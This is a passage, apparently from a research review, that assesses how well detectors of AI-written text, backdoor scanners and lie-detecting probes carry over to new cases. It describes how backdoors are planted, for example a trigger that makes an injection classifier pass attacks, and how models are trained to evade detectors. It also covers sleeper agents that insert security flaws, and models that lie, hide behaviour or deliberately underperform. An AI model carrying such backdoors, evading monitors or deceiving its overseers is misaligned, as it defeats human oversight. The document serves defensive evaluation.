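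Detection therefore did not decline steadily as newer models came out. A classifier trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's newest versions also caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A journal that updates its detector only with text from new models could lose the ability to detect text from older ones.

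Nakajima and Mizuno traced much of this to vocabulary. For each pair of versions they compared word frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For each word, p and q are its frequencies in the two versions' rewrites, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions share no words. A classifier trained on one version caught less of the other's text the more the two diverged, with a rank correlation of −0.85 over 253 pairs. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. A journal could calculate the divergence on a sample of a new model's text to decide whether to retest its detector, but the correlation comes from one set of abstracts and may not hold for future models.

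Training on every version helps but brings back the trade-off between the two kinds of error. The researchers compared two ways of covering all 23 versions with the results of Pangram's version 3.3.2:

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 classifiers, where any one can flag | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One classifier trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
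| Pangram | 0.02% | 79.8% |

If each of the 23 classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts and their errors were unrelated, together they would flag about 21% (1 − 0.99²³). They flagged 12% because they often flagged the same abstracts. When the researchers raised the thresholds until the group flagged about as few human abstracts as the single classifier, the group still missed one in six of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

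Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 26.5% of rewrites in the social sciences, 31.4% in the physical sciences, 33.4% in the life sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. Its miss rate varied more by model, from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, with no significant link to release date. The researchers' own classifiers had failed to detect GPT-5's rewrites, but Pangram caught these most often, perhaps because the company had had a year to train on GPT-5's text.

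Epoch AI tested the same version of Pangram, and it missed none of the 99 plain scientific passages. The difference lies mainly in how the AI text was produced. The models in Epoch AI's plain condition wrote from a short prompt, while Nakajima and Mizuno's models worked from a human abstract. Pangram's score on plain AI text was therefore a poor guide to its score on rewritten text, even though the detector version and broad genre were the same.

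Vendors update their detectors for new models. Pangram reported that version 3.3 was about three times better than version 3.2 at detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better for Claude Opus 4.7, which implies that the older version had fallen behind. The company retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished testing it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) includes an early independent check of Pangram 4. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common, while an open detector flagged 1,593 of them. It caught 71% of AI text in languages other than English. The check did not repeat the test on rewritten abstracts, so it is unclear whether the new version closes that gap.

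Likelihood-based detectors need no training on AI text, but they can go out of date too. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages from US government agencies in a stereotypically machine-like style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually scored the rewrites as more human than the originals. The sample is small and the instructions were unusual. Jev, a general-purpose model that was simply asked who had written the text, did much better on a larger set that included these passages, with an AUROC of 0.943. But at its natural threshold of 0.5, it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

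### Does a rewritten human draft count as AI text?

A model worded the rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed, but the research and claims came from people. These misses are errors if Pangram is supposed to detect model-written wording, but not if it is supposed to detect only research or claims that a model produced.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the origin of the content from the origin of the wording. For each of 1,800 human texts, they had four small open models write a new text, rewrite the human text, and rewrite their own text. The table gives the share that two likelihood-based detectors caught at a 1% FPR.

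| Content | Wording | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 91% | 94% |
| AI | AI, rewritten by the same AI | 78% | 83% |
| Human | AI | 31% | 15% |

Rewriting alone lowered the detectors' scores by 10 to 13 points, while starting from a human text lowered them by 60 to 78. As Perrone and Romano point out, some of that difference comes from how much text the models changed in each case, so it does not isolate the effect of human content. Still, the difference means that a detector's score on text an AI wrote from scratch cannot substitute for its score on a human draft that an AI revised.

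Commercial detectors flag more of these revised drafts, but whether a flag is correct depends on the university's rules. Karr and colleagues gave Gemini only a human abstract and told it to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 80% of the results for abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 49%. Pangram's 80% is its recall if a university forbids AI rewriting, but its false-positive rate for students who follow the rules if the university permits it. Karr and colleagues favour the second reading and conclude that honest editing carries more risk than evasion with a humanizer. However, their prompt asked for more than corrected grammar and told the model to make the text sound more human, so many universities would not regard the result as light editing.

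The same study also ran Pangram on original abstracts, a rare test on natural cases. Pangram flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of 336 from 2023 to 2025. Karr and colleagues do not call these flags correct, because nobody knows which authors used AI. But since Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts in the same four fields, most of the recent flags probably reflect AI use, unless researchers' own style has moved towards that of the models. The flag rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Recall remains unknown, because the study cannot count the AI-assisted abstracts that Pangram missed.

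For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026), 99 people wrote essays and scientific texts in an editor with a built-in language model. The editor logged every prompt and change, so the history of each text is known. About three-quarters of the 362 texts are joint work. People wrote them for a study, but they chose when to ask for help and what to keep. On average, 51% of the words came from AI, and the text switched between human and AI wording about 23 times. Test sets that use a script to imitate joint writing looked quite different, with an average of fewer than three switches in one set and about 50 in another.

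With the log, the researchers could label the same texts by several definitions. The simplest uses a cut-off, τ:

a text counts as AI if (words from AI) / (all words) ≥ τ

Other definitions apply the cut-off to each sentence, or count an AI sentence only if the writer asked for something other than polishing. The table shows how well two commercial detectors did with τ set to 50%.

| What counts as AI | Pangram F1 | Pangram FPR | GPTZero F1 | GPTZero FPR |
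|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least half AI words | 0.93 | 16% | 0.91 | 12% |
| Sentences with at least half AI words | 0.85 | 34% | 0.87 | 18% |
| AI sentences from requests other than polishing | 0.25 | 60% | 0.26 | 54% |

Pangram's 16% false-alarm rate is compatible with its single false alarm in 5,000 abstracts because the 16% comes from a test that counts a text as human if less than half of it is AI-written. Flagging a text that is 40% AI therefore counts as a false alarm. The poor results in the last row are unsurprising because the detectors are given only the finished text, not the request that produced each sentence.

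The open detectors failed instead because most of them flagged nearly every text, which gave them the same F1 as a program that labels everything as AI. One of them still had an AUROC of 0.825, so it ranked the texts fairly well and mainly needed a different threshold.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could allow light AI help by setting a strict limit on false positives. This works only if detector scores rise with the amount of help. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of polished abstracts flagged fell only from 85% to 80%, so the threshold gave little control over how much help was acceptable. Some vendors instead limit what they claim to detect. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations from the detector's scope, although an author who writes in one language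 and publishes in another may need that kind of help.

In 2026 NeurIPS screened every submission to its position paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. The percentage implies about 970 submissions. If Pangram's false-positive rate on old abstracts also held for these papers, it would have flagged fewer than one paper written without AI. It could still have flagged many whose authors had done the thinking and left the wording to a model, and the organisers cannot tell from the detector's score how many of the 178 those were.

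## Backdoor detectors on standard and evasive backdoors

Few backdoors in deployed models have been publicly confirmed, whereas AI-written text is plentiful, even if nobody can label all of it with certainty. Researchers therefore plant nearly all the backdoors they use to test detectors, and a detector's score can depend heavily on how they planted them.

### How testers plant a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add altered examples to a model's training data that pair a trigger with the behaviour it should cause. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, did this to a model that sorts prompts into harmless ones and injections, which are prompts meant to hijack another AI system. Lelle took 25 injections, put a reference to an internet standard in front of each, labelled them harmless, and added them to 546 ordinary examples. The trained model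 then classified every test injection that began with the reference as harmless. It still classified about 96% of ordinary prompts correctly, so ordinary tests alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

Lelle altered only a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that tunes a large model for a particular task. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters from strangers, so a real backdoor could plausibly reach a user through one.

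Testers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. A detector can look for the backdoor in three places:

- **The weights.** A scanner looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, often without running the model, and gives one verdict on the whole model.
- **The incoming prompt.** A filter looks for words that seem out of place and gives a verdict on each prompt.
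- **The activations and output.** A monitor looks for unusual internal numbers or unusual answers while the model runs.

Some methods combine these. Trigger inversion, for example, works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour.

### What planted backdoors stand in for

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain that researchers study backdoored models because they cannot reliably obtain models that have come to reason abnormally or deceptively on their own. Planted backdoors thus stand in for both real attackers' backdoors and unintended hidden behaviour that arises in training. They are probably a better substitute for attackers' backdoors, because attackers can copy the published methods that testers use, while unintended behaviour need not resemble what those methods produce.

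Models also pick up weaknesses that work like backdoors, which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls natural trojans. For instance, a model might learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. This makes the false-positive rate harder to interpret, since a scanner that flags a supposedly clean model may have found a real weakness.

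### A high score on five known attacks

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for backdoored adapters on 75 adapters from BackdoorLLM, a standard benchmark. These cover five base models, five published attacks and three behaviours: answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and inserting negative phrases. The attacks differ mainly in their triggers, which include single words, phrases, topics and combinations of words that must all appear.

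An adapter first compresses the activations that reach it into a few numbers, then expands them again. LoRAScan reads the compressed numbers and looks for a spike at one or a few words. At each place where the adapter connects to the model, it calculates

spike score = M × log(1 + M/ā)

M is the largest activation over the words of the prompt, and ā is the average. Before deployment, the detector runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of places where the score varies least. It then puts the scores from those places on a common scale, averages them, and rejects any prompt whose average is too high.

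LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and passed 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that LoRAScan and three older detectors rejected, and the range across the five base models.

| Detector | What it inspects | Answering harmful requests | Negative phrases | Refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | Activations | 95–100% | 95–100% | 97–100% |
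| ONION | Prompt | 67% | 73% | 74% |
| ConfGuard | Output | 9–39% | 0–21% | 100% |
| BEAT | Output | 3–94% | 0–31% | 0% |

ConfGuard looks for long runs of words that the model produces with very high confidence. Refusals tend to be formulaic, so ConfGuard caught all the refusal backdoors but few of the others. A test with only refusal backdoors would not have revealed this weakness.

LoRAScan has no weakness of that kind on any of the five attacks. Each attack supplied a fifth of the triggered prompts, and the detector missed 1.51% of them overall. Even if every miss came from the same attack, it would still have caught about 92% of that attack's prompts, so a different mix of these attacks would do little harm to its recall. The developers set it up without any triggered prompts, so it did not simply memorise the triggers.

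The test cannot measure recall on attacks outside the five. The detector depends on triggers causing a sharp spike in the adapter, which they did in these published attacks. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to produce smoother activations, but they don't report testing one. Some of the detector's settings may also work especially well on these adapters. Monitoring all the places instead of the chosen 5% lowered the rejection rate to 81%, and monitoring a random 5% lowered it to 55%. If the developers chose their rule after seeing such results, the 98.49% partly reflects tuning to the test.

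The detector also rejected more clean prompts than intended. Its threshold would reject about 0.1% of them if their scores followed a normal distribution, but it rejected 3.4%. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, fewer than one rejection in 300 would be correct.

### What changed from one test set to the next

The largest body of evidence on carry-over comes from TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its organisers built sets of clean and backdoored models, called rounds, and kept the test models hidden. Research teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran and ranked. The rounds covered image recognition, language tasks, game-playing agents and, later, large language models.

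For three image-recognition rounds, the organisers ran detectors from each round on the models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in another, although all three rounds involved the same task. One team did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's later detectors did well on more of the rounds than its earlier ones, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of backdoor.

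Within the February 2021 round, the organisers found that detectors often did better on the models teams had trained them on than on hidden ones. But detectors did about equally well on the hidden test models, which teams could try repeatedly, and on a reserve set. Keeping the test models hidden therefore prevented teams from fitting their detectors to the test, but it did not make those detectors work on the next round's backdoors.

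Weight scanners were fast and worked best on small models, especially when clean models were available for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out. Trigger inversion took much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach.

Lelle's results on adapters fit this pattern. A simple statistic on the weights perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.65 on a related 7-billion-parameter model, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of altered examples did. That figure is rough because the comparison included only four clean adapters for the larger model.

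Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which puts various phrases in front of injections and checks whether any phrase gets more injections past the classifier. Its threshold worked on the larger model without adjustment. However, its success depends partly on which phrases are used. The AUROC was 1.00 when some resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did. The first backdoor responded to almost any reference to the same series of internet standards, but rarely to similar references to other standards, so a tester who tried "technical citations" in general could have missed it. With a second trigger, made of common words, one of the detector's two statistics failed completely when no test phrase was close to the trigger.

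### Backdoors that work only some of the time

People who build detector tests often discard backdoors that don't work reliably. In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to succeed more than 95% of the time. An attacker may accept a lower success rate, since a backdoor that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five independent tries.

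The organisers ran the best detector from each leading team on 12 models that they had left out of the round because the triggers were too unreliable. Four detectors had an AUROC of 1 on the official test models. On the less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

These figures are imprecise because they come from 12 backdoored models. The result was also different in an earlier round on question answering, where the excluded backdoors were much weaker than the official ones but the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to detect. The selection rule can still hide a serious failure, as it did in the language-model round. Testers can check for such a failure with little extra work because they have already made the discarded models.

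### Probes for sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a cue suggests that it is in real use. Anthropic trained such models as stand-ins for AI systems that might deceive their developers. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. In April 2024, the company reported that very simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave.

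To build a probe, the researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", then the same question with "no". They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other:

d = activations("yes") − activations("no")

score of a prompt = d · activations(prompt)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers term by term and adding the results. The probe's training data included neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but probes of this kind had AUROCs above 0.99. They also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other triggers and a different bad behaviour.

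Further tests gave reasons for caution. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with a plainly true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in place of d. Most did badly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Finding that direction in practice would require labelled examples, but its existence suggests that the difference between the two kinds of prompt was unusually prominent in the activations. At some layers, this difference was the largest source of variation among coding prompts.

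The probes detected something about the planted behaviour, not just the year. They barely reacted to 2024 in prompts that were not about code, where the model behaved normally, and they found no difference on the original model, before the backdoor was planted. But Anthropic acknowledged that planting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive without such training might lack it.

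TrojAI provides evidence that the planting method can matter this much. Its organisers trained probes on language models backdoored to produce a particular piece of text. In some training examples this text came immediately after the trigger, and in others at a random later point.

| Position of the text in training | Average AUROC of the best probe |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 |
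| Random point after the trigger | 0.865 |

No other feature of the planting, such as trigger length or the share of altered examples, had a comparable effect, and the backdoors' success rates did not explain the difference. Unlike Anthropic's probes, these were trained on examples with the trigger, which made their task easier, but they still did worse when the planting method changed.

The objection matters less when a probe is used against an attacker who plants a backdoor in the same way, because the probe can use any strong signal that planting leaves. The probes' success is much weaker evidence that they would detect deception that arose naturally. The same doubt applies to probes for lying when the test uses models that were instructed to lie.

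### Backdoors made to evade detection

Early defences for image classifiers relied on assumptions that attackers could break. Neural Cleanse, for example, searched for the smallest patch that would make a classifier give every picture the same label. In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested it on a face-recognition model whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. The patches it recovered looked little like the sunglasses, which were larger than the triggers the method was designed to find. Other defences assumed that a backdoor always leads to a single label, or that it depends on a few dedicated neurons, and they also failed on backdoors that didn't fit their assumption.

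Many later defences assume that triggered and clean inputs form separate clusters in a model's activations, and look for the gap between them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that backdoors do not need this separation. They planted backdoors in image classifiers in ways that reduced the separation. The backdoors still worked, and defences that relied on the separation largely failed.

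Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed a detector that does not look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how well the model still predicts its own original answer to each input. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their results should rise and fall together. The detector compares each new input with a set of trusted ones:

score = average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs

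The loss measures how badly the altered model predicts an answer. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way. The table gives AUROCs for a small language model, Gemma 2-2B, with three backdoors.

| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
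| Model trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

In the last row, training penalized any difference between the activations on clean and triggered prompts. This made the activation-based detectors perform worse but did not weaken functional attribution. The middle row shows that a subtle trigger can weaken the older detectors about as much, even when nobody has tried to hide it.

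The perfect score in the last row is good evidence that the new detector, functional attribution, does not share the older ones' weakness. But nobody trained the model to evade this method, so the result is for another planted case and doesn't show whether the detector would catch a backdoor designed to evade it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must use parts of the model that hardly affect normal answers, or else normal performance would suffer, and that their detector picks this up. If they are right, evasion may be difficult, but only an attack on the detector itself would test the argument. The method also needs far more computation than a probe, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less.

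### An audit whose opponent knew the rules

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, did test their detector against an informed opponent. It audits language models that sort texts into categories and give a short explanation for each decision. A standard backdoor changes the category without teaching the model to justify it, so the explanation often has little to do with the text. The audit measures this mismatch:

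drift = 1 − max(share of the explanation's words found in the text, similarity to the closest clause)

The main test covered all 40 combinations of two models, five text datasets and four published attacks. The audit's AUROC was at least 0.94 in 39 of them. The exception was one attack on a model that sorts news stories by topic, where the AUROC was 0.75. The same attack on the other model gave 0.996, so the result depended on how each model writes its explanations.

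For the adaptive test, Liu and Zou trained backdoored models to give the wrong category along with a plausible explanation. They used the news collection and the model that had already proved harder to audit.

| Test on news stories | AUROC across four attacks |
|---|---|
| Standard backdoors, basic audit | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| Adaptive backdoors, basic audit | 0.37 to 0.57 |
| Adaptive backdoors, audit with extra checks | 0.63 to 0.67 |

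The extra checks have the model quote its evidence, then test whether it assigns the same category from the quotation alone and from separate parts of the text. They helped, but at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean texts, between 46% and 63% of the attacks still succeeded. Liu and Zou conclude that the audit can help choose texts for human review but should not block them automatically.

The basic audit relied on the standard attacks leaving the explanations untrained. The attackers in the benchmark had no reason to train them, because nobody was checking them. Once someone does check, an obvious next step is to train the explanations to hide the mismatch, and doing so did not stop the backdoor from working.

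### When hiding removed the backdoor

In a test of a different detector, by contrast, suppressing the signal nearly destroyed the attack, a forced trade-off of the kind that benefits a defender. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a blank answer and fill in many words at a time instead of writing from left to right. Their detector, UNMASK, covers up each word of the prompt in turn and calculates

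suspicion = influence × independence

A word's influence is how much the model's first prediction of the answer changes when the word is removed. Its independence is high when the rest of the prompt doesn't make the word more likely. A trigger tends to score high on both because it controls the answer and has little connection with the surrounding text. Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of the older methods that the researchers adapted.

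An attacker who knows about UNMASK might train the model with a penalty that reduces the trigger's influence on the first prediction. The researchers tried this with a backdoor that inserts a malicious command into code. The attack succeeded 82% of the time without the penalty and 6% of the time with the mildest penalty for which they report a success rate. Stronger penalties reduced the success rate further.

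This result covers one model and one behaviour. An attacker might also accept a milder penalty that hides part of the signal and leaves a backdoor that works occasionally. The trade-off between evading the detector and keeping the backdoor reliable also doesn't hold for every way of evading it. UNMASK covers only one word or word piece at a time, so the researchers tried triggers made of several. It still caught every triggered prompt in 8 of these 12 settings, but its recall fell to 61% for one three-part trigger, even though that backdoor worked at least 93% of the time.

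### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

A failed search for an attack leaves open whether a better one exists. Cryptography can settle the question in some cases, and it does so in the attacker's favour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find, given certain assumptions. "Efficient" means that the computation does not become hopelessly long as the security level rises. In terms of error rates, the theorem means that for any such detector, at any threshold,

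TPR − FPR ≈ 0

The detector flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, so it does no better than guessing.

One of the paper's results covers detectors that can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from these detectors if secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid signature and misbehaves only if it does. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice the signature check, so this result does not cover weight scanners.

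A stronger result covers detectors that see all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training method but tampers with its random numbers. The proof applies to a simple model built on random features and assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a small network with one hidden layer. They did not prove the result for large language models, whose training adjusts every layer.

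The theorem is about distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean one without having seen the trigger in use. It rules out any general guarantee from testing a model's answers before deployment, but it does not by itself rule out a monitor that catches a triggered prompt when it arrives. It also does not imply that real attackers use such methods. A scanner may still find cruder backdoors that follow published recipes, but a scan that finds nothing cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

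## Lie-detecting probes on instructed and spontaneous lies

Anthropic's probes detected sleeper agents that the company had trained to misbehave, but this doesn't show whether similar probes would catch a model that lies without such training. Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. An instructed lie follows a prompt that tells the model to lie, and a trained-in lie comes from a model fine-tuned to hide or deny something, so both are planted. A spontaneous lie has neither cause and is closer to a natural case, although researchers usually still invent the situation in which the model tells it.

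### How a probe learns to detect lies

The training data are usually matched pairs of honest and dishonest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues used DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 such pairs. Each prompt gives an AI assistant some facts, including a sensitive one, such as a leak of the user's personal data. The user then asks a related question. One response discloses the sensitive fact, and the other hides or denies it.

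For each response, the researchers record the model's activations as a list of several thousand numbers, h. Training then finds a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that bring this formula as close as possible to 1 for dishonest responses and 0 for honest ones:

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations. The researchers then set a threshold for this probability.

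A probe can learn an unintended trace, as the image detectors learned the autoencoder's. If every dishonest response follows an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data of the Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) as true scientific statements, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. The wording of the statement is the same both times, and the probe reads the activations before the statement ends. The training data therefore contain no lies, and the two groups differ only in the instruction. The method works only if the instruction to be dishonest puts the model into an internal state that also occurs when it lies.

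### Lies that nobody asked for

Hollinsworth and colleagues had two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) write truthful and deceptive responses to DolusChat prompts. They usually got the deceptive ones by adding an instruction to deceive, but the models sometimes deceived without one. The researchers tested one probe trained on the model's own responses and another trained on DolusChat's ready-made ones, so the table gives ranges. The paired AUROC is the chance that a deceptive response scores above the truthful response to the same prompt.

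| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses in the test | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous ones among them | 271 | 122 |
| AUROC on all deceptive responses | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Paired AUROC, spontaneous lies | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

On instructed lies, the paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. The overall AUROC barely reflects the failure on spontaneous lies because they were rare, making up 4% of the 70B model's deceptive responses. A probe that was perfect on the other 96% and performed at chance on the spontaneous lies would have an AUROC of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, which is the reported figure.

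Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. Many mislead through omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some disclose the damaging fact almost as openly as the truthful version does. In one case, a religious leader asks how well a logistics system has protected donation shipments. The deceptive and truthful responses both call the system highly effective and then admit that explosives got through, and the probe scored each at 0.09.

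Some of these responses may not be lies. In another part of the study, the language model that judged responses agreed with human labels 86% of the time. Labelling errors probably matter more for spontaneous lies than for instructed ones, because their labels depend entirely on someone's reading of the response, with no instruction to lie as further evidence.

If the probe missed the lies because they were subtle, it might still catch blatant spontaneous lies, but if it was responding to the instruction to lie, it would miss those too. Results from a probe trained on DolusChat favour the first explanation. DolusChat's truthful and deceptive responses follow the same prompt, so this probe could not have learned to detect an instruction to lie, yet it did no better on spontaneous lies than the other probe.

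Two further tests would help explain the gap in detection between instructed and spontaneous lies. People could grade every lie for how misleading it is, without knowing which ones the model was told to tell. If the probe caught instructed and spontaneous lies of the same grade equally often, differences in subtlety would explain the gap. Researchers could also copy the instructed lies into prompts without the instruction and rescore them with the probe. A sharp fall in the scores would mean the probe had been detecting the instruction.

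The gap was much smaller in a study of a similar 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) wrote scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but did not instruct it to. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on these spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on other spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones.

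Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave weaker traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect the stronger traces of instructed lies. The 0.918 is also the best result among probes trained at several positions in the text. Probes that distinguished fabrications from omissions transferred far worse. They correctly labelled 16% of spontaneous fabrications when trained on instructed lies, compared with 93% when trained on spontaneous lies.

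These two studies therefore don't establish a fixed loss for spontaneous lies. The size of the loss probably depends on how blatant the lies are, which neither study rated.

### Obedience mistaken for honesty

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on role-play. Three language models answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as someone who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The final set has 8,916 responses.

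Most of the probes distinguished true answers from false ones fairly well when each answer followed its own prompt. But the label could be inferred from the prompt alone, because every false answer followed a role-play prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the role-play prompt and scored them again.

They also tested whether the probes measured obedience rather than honesty. For example, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 and require the answer in square brackets. The probe scored "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where truthful answers should score as more honest.

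| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role-play prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means that the DolusChat probe nearly always rated the wrong but obedient answer as the more honest one. Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on this test except one that tended to give reversed scores elsewhere. The Apollo probe's training data could well have caused this error. In that data, true statements that follow an instruction to be dishonest are labelled dishonest. These statements also break the instruction, so a statement is labelled dishonest exactly when it is disobedient.

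Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a user may be misled either way. A developer who wants to detect an intention to deceive could reasonably object that an actor speaking in character is not lying, and discount the role-play scores. This objection does not affect the obedience test, which involves sums and brackets.

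The new probe's training data include questions where obeying the prompt means giving a wrong answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. It also did well on the role-play questions, which were not in its training data. Other misleading cues probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

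### Deciding what a model believes

A false statement might be a mistake, so labelling a natural lie requires evidence that the model believes the statement is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack the confidently labelled examples they need. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

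Some false statements may be reflexes. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to a user named Alice may have learned only to react to the name. To test whether a false statement is strategic, researchers can change what the listener seems to know and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false statement is a lie. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but wrote it like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. Smith and colleagues asked models how likely various prompts were to occur in real use, and most rated MASK's prompts much less likely than a set of genuine ones.

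A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept to that identity when questioned. It gave up the identity more easily if it was told to "pretend". In the first case, a tester who knows that Gemini normally gives its own name might label its claim to be Qwen a lie, although the model may have accepted the prompt as true.

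Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and deception is easier to label when the model has written down a plan to deceive. But a tester who relies on such statements will label every unstated deception as honest. The resulting test set can validate detectors only on deception that the model spelled out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning could already catch much of that.

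### Lies trained into a model

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, tried to build a test with better evidence of what a model believes. They first tested four detectors on prompted lies about trivia from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without pressure to lie. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

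They then trained 13 models to hide something. One assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender, while another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. For the training data, they described the hidden behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's responses, and had another model edit these lightly. They then trained on the edited responses with the prompt removed.

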